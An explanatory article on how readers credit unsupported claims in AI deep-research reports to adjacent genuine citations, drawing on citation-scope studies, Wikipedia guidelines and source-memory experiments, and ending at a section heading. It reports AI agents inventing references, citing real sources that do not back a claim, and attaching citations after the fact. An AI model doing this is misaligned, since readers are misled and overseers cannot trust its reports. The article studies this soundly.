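# How readers misattribute unsupported claims to nearby genuine sources in AI-generated reports

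## How supported and unsupported claims sit together in an AI-generated report

Misattribution is a reader's mistake about where a claim came from. A report can mix claims supported by a cited source with claims supported by nothing the reader could look up. When both appear in the same paragraph and in the same tone, a reader may credit an unsupported claim to the genuine source cited beside it and accept it without checking. People made this mistake long before AI systems wrote anything, but these systems now produce long, heavily cited documents in less than an hour, which gives readers many more chances to make it.

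### What a deep research agent produces

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) defines a deep research agent as a system that turns evidence from across the web into a structured analytical report, and reduces it to three tools: search the web, fetch a page, and stop. Given a question *q*, the agent searches and fetches until it has a pool of documents *D*, then writes the report *r* = *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*q*, *D*). Here θ stands for the language model's trained parameters, which carry what it learned before receiving the question. A sentence in the report may therefore come from the pool, from training or from both, and it will read the same in each case.

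OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and Elicit all sell systems of this type. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) finds that most designs converge on one loop: plan, retrieve, read, update, synthesize. Some divide the work further. In *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026), several reader agents extract snippets from web pages in parallel, an aggregator condenses the snippets into short reports, and a writer agent composes the final text from those reports.

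AI-generated reports look like professional research. OpenAI's developer guide, *Deep research*, describes earlier deep research models as able to synthesize hundreds of sources "at the level of a research analyst". The company's user help page, *Deep research in ChatGPT*, says reports include a table of contents, a section of sources used, and citations or links "so you can verify the information". Citations usually appear in the running text, which the survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) calls the default style for presenting evidence in AI-written text.

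According to Ansari's *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), a study of invented references in machine-learning papers, a writer who cites a work assures readers that it exists and that its contents are what the writer claims. This assurance covers only the claim or run of claims being cited, not the rest of the paragraph.

### An invented paragraph about a bus-lane trial

The following paragraph is invented, as are its sources and the city of Port Ellery. Suppose a deep research agent wrote it for a council considering a similar scheme.

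> Average bus trip times in Port Ellery fell by 12 per cent during the trial.¹ Ridership rose by a third. Local shops lost no trade.² A follow-up study confirmed the effect.³

A council officer who looked up every note would find this:

| Claim | Note | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Trip times fell by 12 per cent | 1 | A genuine evaluation by the city, with that figure in it |
| Ridership rose by a third | none | Nothing: no source in the report gives a ridership figure |
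| Local shops lost no trade | 2 | A genuine survey of shopkeepers, with mixed results |
| A follow-up study confirmed the effect | 3 | Nothing: the study does not exist |

Only the trip-time sentence keeps both parts of the promise.

The ridership sentence is an uncited claim, meaning it carries no citation. It is also an unsupported claim, because no source cited anywhere in the report backs it. An uncited claim can still be supported if a source cited elsewhere in the report backs it. Being unsupported doesn't make a claim false, either. Perhaps ridership in Port Ellery did rise by a third, and the agent never found the page that would prove it.

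The sentence about shops has a wrong citation, meaning that it cites a real source that does not support the claim. The survey covers the right subject, but its findings are weaker than the sentence, so this is an overstated claim. The citation would also be wrong if note 2 led to a source on an unrelated subject, such as a page about parking fines. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) gives examples of both kinds from the published scientific literature. In one, a sentence on organic materials in electronic devices cited work so unrelated that the cited researchers later published an article about the miscitation. In another, a paper credited researchers with recommending a number of focus groups when they had only carried out a statistical study.

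Another kind of unsupported claim pairs a real finding with a real source that does not support it. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 papers in which AI agents reported their own experiments. About four in five of the unsupported numbers did exist in the agent's files, but they came from a different experiment, metric or run than the one the paper named. The study calls these numbers "misattributed", which here refers to the agent's error and not a reader's. A test that only checked whether a number appeared somewhere in the files accepted 87 to 95 per cent of the misattributed numbers. The sources were experiment logs, not web pages, but a reader who searches a cited page for "12 per cent" and stops at the first match runs the same risk.

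The last sentence of the paragraph cites a fabricated reference, one to a work that does not exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarizes Ansari's analysis of 100 fabricated references from 53 papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in which 66 were entirely invented and 27 had only some details corrupted. This is the only failure in the paragraph that a reader can establish without reading a source, since a search for the title will usually settle it. Checking the sentence about shops takes much more work, because someone has to open the survey, read it, and judge whether "mixed results" supports "lost no trade".

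### When a source supports a claim

The usual starting point for judging whether a claim is supported is *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021), which defines when a statement is "attributable to identified sources". Its basic definition applies to a statement *s* that a reader can interpret once the time *t* is fixed. The system must supply, along with *s*, some identified parts *P* of a body of sources, such as a paragraph on a web page. A generic hearer must also be willing, at a chosen level of confidence, to affirm the sentence "According to *P*, *s*", with *s* read as of time *t*.

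The test allows for some reasoning. One of their examples is the claim that George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The source paragraph gives his date of birth, February 1943, and the month of release, November 1968. It doesn't state his age, but a hearer can subtract the dates and affirm that "according to" this paragraph he was 25.

Most sentences can't be tested without their context. Nobody can check "He was 25 years old" without knowing who "he" is and when this was, so Rashkin and colleagues first spell the sentence out in full, then test the full version. In the bus-lane paragraph, "A follow-up study confirmed the effect" has no definite meaning until the reader decides what "the effect" was. It could be the shorter trips alone, or it could as easily be shorter trips, higher ridership and unharmed shops together. In the second case, a study that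 does not exist appears to support a figure that has no source.

A reader who has the city's evaluation would affirm the statement "According to the evaluation, trip times fell by 12 per cent". No one who has read the shopkeepers' survey should affirm that shops lost no trade. The ridership sentence fails the first condition because the agent supplied no *P* to test it against.

Rashkin and colleagues deliberately limit the definition to whether a statement follows from its source, regardless of whether the statement is true. The first sentence would still meet the definition if the city's evaluation had measured trip times badly.

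A yes-or-no test makes the line between support and overstatement look sharper than it is. In *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026) gave four commercial AI systems a short report that included a fictional company's revenue, then asked about that revenue. One system repeated the figure exactly, one quoted it with the words around it, one rounded it, and one wrote "revenue" where the report had "total revenue". All four answers count as supported, although the last contains a small assumption that the user might not share. To answer a question such as "Is the company doing well?", a system has to go beyond the text and decide what doing well consists of. Sarkar and colleagues propose that interfaces show readers whether the system quoted, paraphrased, deduced, or made an inference that relies on an unstated premise. They have not yet tested such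 labels on readers, but their proposal identifies fairly well where overstatement tends to arise, which is where a writer turns several findings into one verdict, such as "lost no trade" for a mixed survey.

### Citation scope

The ridership sentence stands between notes 1 and 2, and the reader can't tell from the page how much text either note covers. Citation scope is the text that a writer means a citation to cover. Most citation styles don't mark it, and the conventions that readers have learned conflict.

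American Psychological Association style treats a citation in every sentence as excessive. As Alverno College quotes the rule, a writer who paraphrases one source over several sentences should cite it in the first and then omit the citation as long as the source stays clear and unchanged. A reader used to this convention will take note 1 to cover the ridership sentence as well. A note can also cover the sentences before it. An editor asked The Chicago Manual of Style's question-and-answer page *Citation, Documentation of Sources* about a book that told stories several paragraphs long, quoted throughout from a single source, with one note after the last quotation. The copy editor wanted the note after the first. The answer was that "either method is fine", provided that a single note at the end gives all the page references. A reader who has seen many such notes may credit the ridership figure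 to note 2.

The sentence has no source, so both readings are wrong, though reasonable. To see this, a reader would have to treat the missing note as a sign that the claim is unsupported. The content also suggests that a source exists, since a city that measured trip times would very likely have counted passengers.

Fetahu, Markert and Anand (2017), in *Fine-Grained Citation Span Detection for References in Wikipedia*, measured how much text each citation covers. They took 509 pairs of a citation and its paragraph from 134 Wikipedia articles, split each paragraph into fragments at the punctuation marks, and labelled each fragment as covered by the source or not. Most citations covered between half a sentence and a full one. More than 20 per cent covered several sentences, so a reader who assumed that each citation covers one sentence would often be wrong. The covered text was not always continuous.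 Among citations to web pages that covered more than one sentence and up to two, 19 per cent skipped a sentence in between, and that skipped sentence could contain an unsupported claim.

Labelling was slow because annotators had to read the whole source as well as the paragraph. Each item took up to 2.4 minutes on average, and the team judged the task too complex for crowd workers. Two annotators who worked this way agreed closely (a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement). Careful people can therefore establish scope by reading the source, but the study does not show what readers with only the article would assume.

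The data behind an AI report can be more precise than what readers see. In OpenAI's developer guide, each citation is stored with a web address, a title, and a start and end position in the text. The guide asks developers to show users a visible, clickable citation. Proposals to mark on the page which words a source supports respond to this difference between the stored data and the display.

### The same problem on Wikipedia

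Wikipedia's volunteers encountered the problem in the ridership sentence years ago, because anyone can add a line to a paragraph that someone else has footnoted. Their guideline on citing sources addresses it under the term "text–source integrity". According to the guideline, an inline citation should show which part of the material the source supports, and adding unsourced material to a footnoted sentence or paragraph is "highly misleading if placed to appear that the cited source supports it".

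In the guideline's example, the sentence "The sun is pretty big" has a footnote to a book about the sun. An editor must not expand it to "The sun is pretty big, but the moon is not so big" and leave the one footnote at the end, because the book would then seem to support the claim about the moon. Putting a separate footnote directly after each fact avoids this. If several sources must share one footnote, the editor can state in it which source supports which point.

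Wikipedia editors have less formal names for this fault. Wikipedia's essay on cuckoo editing, one contributor's advice with no official standing, describes text inserted between a statement and its reference, like a cuckoo's egg in another bird's nest. In its example, a footnoted sentence in a plant article placed the plant's origin in Southeast Asia, and someone added "It is native to India" just before the footnote. The essay's author caught the change only because it was recent, and admits that a later reading would probably have raised no more than a passing doubt. Another Wikipedia essay, *Don't hijack references*, describes an editor who updates a census figure in a table but leaves the old source in place. It says many of these edits are honest mistakes by newcomers, although vandals also favour the trick.

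The reader sees an ordinary footnoted paragraph whether or not it was written in good faith. AI systems have since begun to produce the same pattern. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding 'Hallucinations' to Wikipedia Articles* describes machine-translated articles in which sources had been swapped and unsourced sentences added without explanation. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) recounts that the editors of English Wikipedia banned text from AI chatbots in March 2026.

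### Support and faithfulness

Citation support concerns whether the cited source backs the claim, and citation faithfulness concerns whether the system actually relied on that source when it wrote the claim. Many papers use "faithfulness" loosely to mean support. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a user who asks for the capital of Germany. The system has retrieved one document stating that Berlin is the capital and another praising Berlin's night-life. Suppose the model produces "Berlin" from its training and only then searches for a document to cite, which the paper calls post-rationalization. If it cites the first document, the citation has support even though the model never used the document. If it cites the second because the word "Berlin" occurs there, the citation is wrong. Under the paper's formal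 definition, a citation is faithful only if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal influence on it.

A reader can check whether a source supports a claim by opening the page, but cannot check whether the citation is faithful, because a citation the agent relied on looks the same as one it found afterwards. Support is enough for deciding whether to believe the trip-time figure. Faithfulness matters when the reader uses one citation to judge the sentences around it. Someone who checks note 1 and finds the 12 per cent figure may conclude that the agent was working from the city's evaluation, and that the next sentence probably came from there too. That conclusion does not follow if the agent wrote the paragraph from its training and matched sources to it afterwards.

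### Two moments of error

A reader can credit the ridership figure to the city's evaluation at two different times. The first is while the page is in view. The reader misjudges how much of the text the notes cover, or never considers the question, and could correct the mistake by clicking a note, but nothing prompts them to do so. Wiki Education, which trains new Wikipedia editors, saw something similar when it rechecked articles from its own programmes. An AI detector had flagged 178 of 3,078 new articles, and about half the staff spent a month checking them. In *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, the organisation reports that only 7 per cent of the flagged articles had fake sources, but more than two-thirds failed verification because they contained plausible sentences cited to real, relevant sources in which the information did not appear. Most of the edits that the staff reverted had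 "seemed acceptable with a cursory review". The case shows people accepting wrong citations that the text itself provides, like the one in the shops sentence. It is weaker evidence about the ridership sentence, where the reader has to connect the claim to the source.

The second moment comes later, when the reader is working from memory. A week after reading the report, the council officer writes in a memo that the city's own evaluation found ridership up by a third. The officer remembers the figure, remembers that the report cited an official evaluation, and attributes the figure to that evaluation. Psychologists use the term source monitoring for the mental processes by which people decide where a piece of information came from. The officer may even have noticed on first reading that the sentence had no note, then forgotten that detail but remembered the number.

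Each moment requires different evidence. Experiments with citations, layouts and links can show what readers infer while reading a page, and a clearer layout might prevent that error altogether. A clearer layout would help the officer with the memo only if some trace of it remained in memory, which is a question for memory research.

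## How people remember and guess where a claim came from

Psychologists distinguish between source memory, which is recollecting where a claim came from, and source guessing, which is working out a likely source from what the claim is about. The council officer who credited the ridership figure to the city's evaluation must have guessed, at least in part, because the figure had no source to recollect. Memory experiments show how often people guess in this way and which sources they tend to choose.

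### Memories without source labels

The main theory in this field is the source-monitoring framework, which Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay published in 1993. *Monitoring what is real* (Garrison, Bond and colleagues, 2017) summarizes the framework's central idea: memories have no labels showing where they came from, so people infer the origin from a memory's other features. These include time and place, sensory details such as colour or pitch, meaning and emotion, and traces of the person's own thinking. Someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures will probably decide that it came from the radio.

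Most of these inferences are quick and fairly automatic. People can also check a memory against other knowledge. They may doubt it when someone else who was there remembers the event differently, or trust it more after finding a train ticket that supports it. The council officer could reopen the report to check, but would first need a reason to doubt the memory.

People infer a claim's source best when different sources leave different traces. In an earlier experiment that Garrison and colleagues describe, people heard a speaker say some words and imagined others. They were more likely to claim later that they had heard an imagined word if they had imagined it in the speaker's voice. An officer who read the city's evaluation and the shopkeepers' survey separately could use their different layouts and writing styles to tell them apart. In an AI-generated report, both appear in the same style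 and typeface, as does the ridership figure, and the only difference is a small superscript number.

Readers can also mistake their own conclusions for something they read. Garrison and colleagues gave 45 people familiar word pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy", sometimes leaving out the second word so that participants had to supply it. In a test immediately afterwards, participants more often mistook a word they had supplied for one they had seen or heard than the other way round. Word pairs are very different from policy reports, but an officer who reads that bus trips got faster might similarly think "so more people will have taken the bus" and later remember this as a finding.

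One explanation is that people expect to remember coming up with an idea themselves, so they assume that a memory with no trace of effort came from an outside source. Psychologists call this the "it had to be you" effect. A reader might reason similarly about footnotes ("I would have noticed if that had no source"), although the experiment did not test this.

### What readers keep from several documents

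The source-monitoring framework deals mostly with single items, but reading researchers have studied what people take away from a set of documents on one subject. Their standard description of successful comprehension is the documents model, which *More Than (Single) Text Comprehension?* (Mahlow, Hahnel and colleagues, 2020) divides into two parts. The integrated situation model is the reader's overall picture of what happened, combined from all the documents. The intertext model holds information about the sources, such as who wrote each one, when and why. Links between the two record who said what.

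*Effects of context and discrepancy when reading multiple documents* (Schoor, Rouet and Britt, 2022) describes two ways in which readers fall short of this. Some form a separate picture of each document and never combine them. Others develop a "mush model", merging the contents and losing track of the sources. After reading the paragraph about Port Ellery, an officer with a full documents model would remember that a city evaluation found shorter trips, that the sentence about trade came from a survey of shopkeepers, and that the ridership figure had no note. An officer with a mush model would remember only that the bus lane sped up the buses, attracted passengers and did shops no harm. This officer could summarise the paragraph fairly but would lack the information needed to question any part of it.

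Deep research agents make a mush model more likely because they give the reader one text that merges several documents instead of the documents themselves. Mahlow and colleagues cite a study in which people noticed and described conflicts more often when they read several documents than when they read the same content as a single text. In their own tests of 501 German university students, understanding single texts and understanding multiple documents were separate but closely related abilities (a correlation of 0.84). Someone who understands single texts well may therefore be somewhat less good at keeping sources apart.

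Contradictions between sources help readers remember who said what. Schoor and colleagues describe an experiment by Braasch and others, who gave undergraduates short news reports in which two sources either agreed or disagreed. In one report, for example, a detective blamed a fire on sabotage and a journalist blamed an electrical fault. When the sources disagreed, students looked back at them more often, cited them more in their summaries and remembered them better. Other researchers have repeated this result with similar short reports. Results are more mixed when the contradiction is between whole texts, and one such study, with four topics, found no effect on attention to sources. Still, a report that smooths over disagreement between its sources removes one of the few things known to make readers ask who said what. The four sentences about Port Ellery, for example, all favour the bus lane,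 so they give readers no contradiction to notice.

### Separating memory from guessing

Someone who doesn't remember where a claim came from can still guess correctly, about half the time if there are only two possible sources. Researchers therefore estimate memory and guessing separately, using a statistical model that Bayen, Murnane and Erdfelder developed in 1996.

Most of the experiments below have the same design. Participants read a series of statements, some labelled as advertisements and others as coming from a trustworthy institute. Later they see the same statements without labels, mixed with new ones. They judge each statement "old" or "new" and, if they choose "old", say which source it came from. The multinomial model treats each answer as the end of a path through a tree, with a probability at every fork.

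| Parameter | Probability that a participant |
|---|---|
| *D* | recognizes an old statement as old (or a new one as new) |
| *d* | remembers the source of a statement they recognize |
| *a* | guesses "advertising" for a recognized statement whose source they have forgotten |
| *b* | guesses "old" for a statement they do not recognize |
| *g* | guesses "advertising" for an unrecognized statement that they have guessed is old |

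An advertisement can be credited to the institute in two ways. The participant may recognize the statement (*D*), fail to remember its source (1 − *d*) and guess "institute" (1 − *a*). Or the participant may fail to recognize it (1 − *D*), guess that it is old anyway (*b*) and then guess "institute" (1 − *g*). Adding the two gives the probability of misattribution:

*P*(institute | advertisement) = *D*(1 − *d*)(1 − *a*) + (1 − *D*)*b*(1 − *g*)

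Researchers can't observe these probabilities directly, so they look for the values that best reproduce the participants' answers. The full two-source model has eight parameters, because *D* can differ between advertisements, institute statements and new statements, and *d* can differ between the two sources. The answers provide only six independent counts, which is too few to estimate all eight parameters. Researchers therefore set some parameters equal, for instance by assuming that people recognize both kinds of old statement equally well, and then test whether the simplified model still fits.

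### Ten minutes after reading a label

Bell, Mieth and Buchner (2020), in *Source memory for advertisements*, used this method to test how well people remember labels. They wrote 260 statements about invented brands and selected the 80 that raters found most believable and the 80 least believable. For example, raters found it believable that a brand of glucose tablets had done well in a standardized test, but not that only a certain brand of cornflakes made breakfast irresistible.

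In the first experiment, 122 students read 80 of these statements. A red label marked half of them as advertisements, and a blue label credited the other half to an independent "Foundation for Brand Testing". Bell and colleagues assigned the labels at random, so a believable statement was equally likely to get either one. Participants rated how credible each statement was, given its content and source. They then spent about ten minutes memorizing digits before taking a surprise memory test.

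Participants recognized statements well, with *D* at about .8, but their memory for sources was much worse. Estimates of *d* ranged from .02 for unbelievable advertisements to .37 for believable statements from the foundation, and the other two were both .32. A participant who recognized a statement therefore typically remembered its source about a third of the time. The .02 estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of .12. A second experiment, with 111 students, added unlabeled statements. Source memory was lower still, at .08 for advertisements and .14 to .24 for the foundation.

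Participants had certainly noticed the labels. While reading, they rated believable statements on a scale from −3 to +3, giving an average of 1.37 when the source was the foundation and 0.66 when it was an advertisement. By the memory test, this gap had shrunk from 0.71 to 0.27. Similarly, the officer noticed the missing note and later forgot it.

When participants had forgotten the source of a statement, they were more likely to guess "advertising" if it was unbelievable and the foundation if it was believable, even though the random labelling made believability useless as a clue. Outside the laboratory, this rule will often give the right answer, since careful organizations tend to make more sober claims. It works badly for AI-generated reports if an unsupported claim, like the ridership figure, is the sort of thing a good source would contain.

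### Belief as a clue to the source

Repetition and other evidence, as well as wording, can make a statement more believable and so affect where people think it came from. Bell and colleagues describe two experiments that Fragale and Heath published in 2004, in which the researchers changed how much people believed a statement and then asked them to identify its source. In the first, participants who had encountered an urban myth about contaminated food several times were more likely to credit it to *Consumer Reports*, an American magazine known for product tests, than to the *National Enquirer*, a tabloid. In the second, participants read about a murder and learned that DNA evidence tied one suspect to it. They later tended to credit statements incriminating that suspect to a serious newspaper, more so than statements incriminating someone else.

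An AI agent may repeat an unsupported figure in the summary, body and conclusion of a long report. The repetition may lead readers to believe the figure, and believing it may lead them to assume it came from a respectable source, which then gives them another reason to believe it. Fragale and Heath's experiments support the first two steps. The third is plausible, but the experiments did not test it.

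Forgetting a source may also change what people believe. During the Second World War, researchers studying a US Army film found that some opinions had moved further toward the film's position after a delay than immediately after the showing. They called this the sleeper effect, and suggested that viewers first discounted the film because they suspected the motives behind it, then remembered what it said but forgot where the message came from.

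Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale students identical articles attributed to different sources. For example, an article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine was attributed to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Oppenheimer was considered trustworthy by 94 per cent of the students, and *Pravda* by 1 per cent. Students learned the facts about equally well from both kinds of source (84 and 82 per cent correct), but immediately afterwards a net 23 per cent of cases had moved towards the article's position when the source was credible, compared with 7 per cent when it was not. Four weeks later, the students had tended to separate the content from the source, and their initial scepticism had faded. The main analysis includes only 61 students, because attendance at the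 course was optional.

In Bell and colleagues' 2020 ratings, by contrast, the gap between advertisements and foundation statements closed almost entirely because the foundation's statements lost credibility. Ratings of believable advertisements barely changed, from 0.66 to 0.64. Participants knew that half of what they had read was advertising, so they had reason to distrust any statement whose source they had forgotten. Readers who think every claim in a report has a genuine source have no such reason, so the older result may be the better guide to how they respond.

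### Rare and common untrustworthy statements

Unsupported claims may be rare in one report and very common in another. Bell, Mieth and Buchner (2022), in *Coping with high advertising exposure*, examined how the proportion of advertisements affects memory and guessing. Their first experiment had 93 participants and used the earlier design, except that all the statements were moderately credible. Advertisements made up 20 of the 80 statements for one group and 60 for the other. The table gives the researchers' estimates.

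| Parameter | 25 per cent advertising | 75 per cent advertising |
|---|---|---|
| *D*, recognizing the statement | .81 | .78 |
| *d*, remembering the source | .23 | .36 |
| *b*, guessing "old" | .27 | .30 |
| *a*, guessing "advertising" if recognized | .49 | .78 |
| *g*, guessing "advertising" if not recognized | .62 | .75 |

With 25 per cent advertising, the first path to misattribution has a probability of .81 × .77 × .51, or .318, and the second has a probability of .19 × .27 × .38, or .019, for a total of .338. Participants judged an advertisement "old" with probability .81 + (.19 × .27), or .861. They therefore credited about 39 per cent (.338 / .861) of the advertisements they judged old to the institute.

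With 75 per cent advertising, the two paths come to .110 and .017. Participants judged .846 of the advertisements old, and the share of those credited to the institute falls to about 15 per cent. Any single advertisement was therefore more than twice as likely to be mistaken for an institute finding when advertisements were rare.

Both memory and guessing contributed to this difference, but guessing mattered more. If the participants who saw few advertisements had remembered sources as well as the other group (*d* = .36) and guessed as before, the 39 per cent would have dropped only to 33. If they had kept their poorer memory but guessed as the other group did, it would have dropped to 17.

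Participants who saw more advertisements credited a smaller share of them to the institute, but a slightly larger number. Those who saw 20 credited about seven to the institute, and those who saw 60 credited about eight. Advertisements made up about 18 per cent of all the old statements that the first group attributed to the institute, and 48 per cent for the second group. A report with many unsupported claims is still worse to rely on, even if readers are more likely to suspect each of those claims.

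The suspicion also led participants to misattribute more of the institute's own statements. With 75 per cent advertising, they attributed about half of these statements to advertising, compared with 39 per cent in the other group. A reader who has learned to distrust a report will also reject some of its well-supported claims.

The result held in a fourth experiment, in which 89 people read the statements online without being asked to judge their credibility. They recognized far fewer of the statements, but the same calculation gives similar misattribution rates of 39 per cent when advertisements were rare and 22 per cent when they were common.

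### How suspicious people are when they guess

In probability matching, people guess each source in proportion to how often they saw it, so a group that saw 25 per cent advertising would guess "advertising" a quarter of the time. The participants in Bell and colleagues' first experiment guessed it about half the time or more (.49 and .62), which reduced their errors. They credited the institute with 39 per cent of the advertisements they said they had seen before, but would have credited it with 59 per cent if they had matched the true proportion.

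Bell and colleagues attribute the excess to a sceptical bias. A simpler explanation would be that people guess closer to fifty-fifty when they are unsure. This fits the results of the fourth experiment fairly well, since participants guessed "advertising" too often when it was rare (.46) and too seldom when it was common (about .67). The third experiment separates the two explanations. Its 179 participants read equal numbers of statements from two institutes. One group learned that both were respectable, while the other learned that the second belonged to a fraudulent advertising agency. Participants guessed the second institute with a probability of .55 when it was fraudulent and about .48 when it was respectable. The scepticism is therefore real, but a shift of about seven points is too small to account for most of the excess in the first experiment.

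Participants in these studies also knew that some of the statements were advertisements, but a reader of an AI-generated report may not consider that a claim could have no source at all. Setting *a* and *g* to zero in the formula represents a reader who never guesses "no source". With the other values for 25 per cent advertising unchanged, the share of misattributed statements rises from 39 to 78 per cent. Nobody has measured such a reader, so the figure only illustrates how much misattribution depends on whether people consider that a claim may have no source.

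In a 2017 study by Pena and colleagues, which Bell and colleagues summarize, participants watched a video of a mock crime and then read an account of it in which 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the information was false. More misinformation led to more memory errors, but it also made participants doubt the account. Those who doubted it paid more attention to where their information came from, which reduced the misinformation's effect on their memory. An account that was only 20 per cent false gave them less reason to be careful. The same may be true of a report in which nearly every claim the reader checks is correct.

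### Statements with no label

Unlike an advertisement, the ridership sentence has no label to warn the reader. Its closest match in these studies is the group of statements that Bell and colleagues showed without a label. To get one of these right, a participant had to remember that it had no label.

People were usually very bad at remembering that a statement had no label. In the 2020 study, the probability of remembering this about a recognized statement was .04 for believable statements and .00 for unbelievable ones. In the second experiment of 2022, it was .08 with few advertisements and .04 with many.

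The one exception was the condition in which both labelled institutes were respectable, which is also the condition most like a report with genuine citations. Participants in this condition remembered the absence of a label with a probability of .26, although they could hardly remember which institute had made a given statement (.05). When every named source is equally good, whether a statement has a source matters more than which source it is, so perhaps participants paid attention to that distinction.

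Even so, a value of .26 means that participants often had to guess. The three-source version of the model adds a branch to the simpler one for guessing "no label". In this condition, participants recognized unlabelled statements with a probability of .75, and guessed "no label" for 30 per cent of those whose status they had forgotten. Adding up the paths through the tree shows that participants credited about 52 per cent of the unlabelled statements they judged old to one of the two respectable institutes, neither of which had made them. This was after a short delay, and the statements appeared one at a time with a label either plainly present or absent, which made a missing label easier to notice than a missing footnote in the middle of a paragraph.

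### Facts, opinions and second-hand claims

Reports consist largely of factual statements, and people seem to remember the sources of facts less well than those of opinions. Mirny and Spiller (2025), in *Source Memory Is More Accurate for Opinions than for Facts*, tested this in 13 experiments with 7,510 participants. In the first, people saw eight sources, each with a name, a photograph, two facts and two opinions. When they later had to pick the source of each claim from 16 faces, they were right for 47 per cent of opinions and 34 per cent of facts. Picking at random from the eight faces they had seen would have given 12.5 per cent. The difference between opinions and facts was smaller in later experiments, usually between three and five percentage points.

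Their explanation is that people learn something about a person from that person's opinion, which links the two in memory, and that they learn less from a fact about the world. When a source stated a fact about themselves, such as playing tennis every Monday, participants remembered the source about as well as they did for opinions. A fact about the world, such as "Trip times fell by 12 per cent", does little to distinguish the city that measured it from anyone else who might have.

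Two of the other experiments bear on AI-generated reports. In one, some participants believed that the people in the photographs were passing on other people's book reviews. They identified the source of 27 per cent of the facts, compared with 34 per cent for participants who believed that the people in the photographs had written the reviews themselves. An AI agent also passes on what others have written, although the reader of a report has to remember the original source, not the agent. In the other experiment, some sources were doctors and some were laypeople. In an exploratory analysis, participants credited laypeople's facts to doctors more often than they did laypeople's opinions, so factual wording may by itself suggest an expert.

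Mirny and Spiller also report three supplementary experiments in which participants remembered the sources of opinions no better than the sources of facts. One used invented media outlets instead of people, and another used paragraph-long film reviews. These materials are closer to a cited report than faces and single sentences are, so the difference between facts and opinions may not apply to such reports. Accuracy would probably still be low, as participants named the right outlet for about 27 per cent of the headlines and the right source for about 21 per cent of the claims in the film reviews.

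### Remembering what an AI system contributed

The experiments described so far used labels and sentences that researchers had prepared. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026) studied text that people had produced themselves, with or without a chatbot. The 184 participants thought of solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, then wrote a sentence about each solution. Each person used the chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences, so it helped with both the idea and the sentence for some solutions, only one of them for others, and neither for the rest. About a week later, participants saw their sentences again and were asked where each idea and its wording had come from.

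| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Idea source correct | Sentence source correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant alone | Participant alone | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| With chatbot | Participant alone | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Participant alone | With chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| With chatbot | With chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% |

When participants had written a sentence around the chatbot's idea, they usually remembered the idea as their own, and identified its source correctly only 37.7 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The test showed them the sentence but not the original idea, and the pattern in the table is what we would expect if they judged where the idea came from by who wrote the sentence. A reader who judges a claim by the cited passage around it would be taking a similar shortcut, and would misattribute the claim when it and the passage have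 different origins.

Using the multinomial model, Zindulka and colleagues estimated that participants who recognized a solution truly remembered the source of the idea 39 per cent of the time and the source of the sentence 62 per cent. They had spent more than an hour on the task and produced much of the material themselves. The model did not capture all the variation between items, so the estimates are best read as averages.

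Participants also overestimated their overall accuracy, by 12 per cent for ideas and 6 per cent for sentences. In the mixed cases, they were about equally confident in their right and wrong answers about where an idea had come from, averaging about 80 out of 100. A colleague could therefore learn very little about the ridership figure's source from the officer's certainty that it came from the city.

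This study is about writers, and remembering whether an idea was one's own is a different task from remembering which document a figure came from. But it applies quite directly to the officer's next step, which is to put the ridership figure into the memo in their own words. After that, nothing in the wording shows that the figure came from an AI-generated report.

### When the page is still in view

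All of these experiments tested memory after participants could no longer see the material. A reviewer, who reads a report to decide whether it can be relied on, normally has it open and can look back to check whether the trip-time sentence had a note. Low values of *d* are therefore poor evidence about what a careful reviewer will miss on the page.

Guessing is harder to rule out, because the reviewer still has to infer which source, if any, the ridership sentence came from. The reviewer has much the same clues as people in the memory tests, such as how plausible the claim is. People may well use these clues the same way with the text in front of them, but the memory experiments can't establish this.

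Reviewers also have a reason to pay attention to sources, which most of these participants lacked. Bell and colleagues' participants did not know they would be asked about sources, and fewer than one in ten of Zindulka and colleagues' participants guessed that the second session would be about remembering their earlier work. Earlier research that Mirny and Spiller cite found that people remember sources better if they know in advance that the information may be important. In an eyewitness study that Bell and colleagues describe, people given an account from someone with a motive to mislead monitored sources as much as people explicitly told to learn them. A reviewer who starts out suspicious should do better than the students did, though no figure exists for how much.

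Other differences, however, suggest that report readers may remember sources less well than the students did. The students were tested after about ten minutes at most, and Bell and colleagues expect longer delays to weaken source memory and give guessing more influence. The statements were also short and separate, and each had its label right beside it. Readers of a report must work out what each note covers before they can remember the source correctly. On the other hand, they may remember an argument they follow closely better than 80 unrelated sentences about invented brands.

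Even with the report open, a reviewer relies on memory for whatever is not on the screen. Someone who reads ten pages of the city's evaluation, closes it and returns to the report has to remember whether the evaluation mentioned ridership. But they have also read the ridership figure in the report, next to a citation of the evaluation. If they mix up the two documents, they may mistakenly remember seeing the figure in the evaluation and mark the claim as checked.

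## What citations do to readers' trust, and how often readers check them

The council officer can click note 1 and look for the ridership figure in the city's evaluation. An officer who doesn't click may still find three notes in one paragraph reassuring. Researchers have measured how much citations reassure readers and how often readers open them, mostly in experiments with short chatbot answers. The results seem to conflict. In two experiments, citations raised trust, and bad citations did little to lower it, but in a third, citations helped people reject wrong answers.

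### Trust in answers with and without citations

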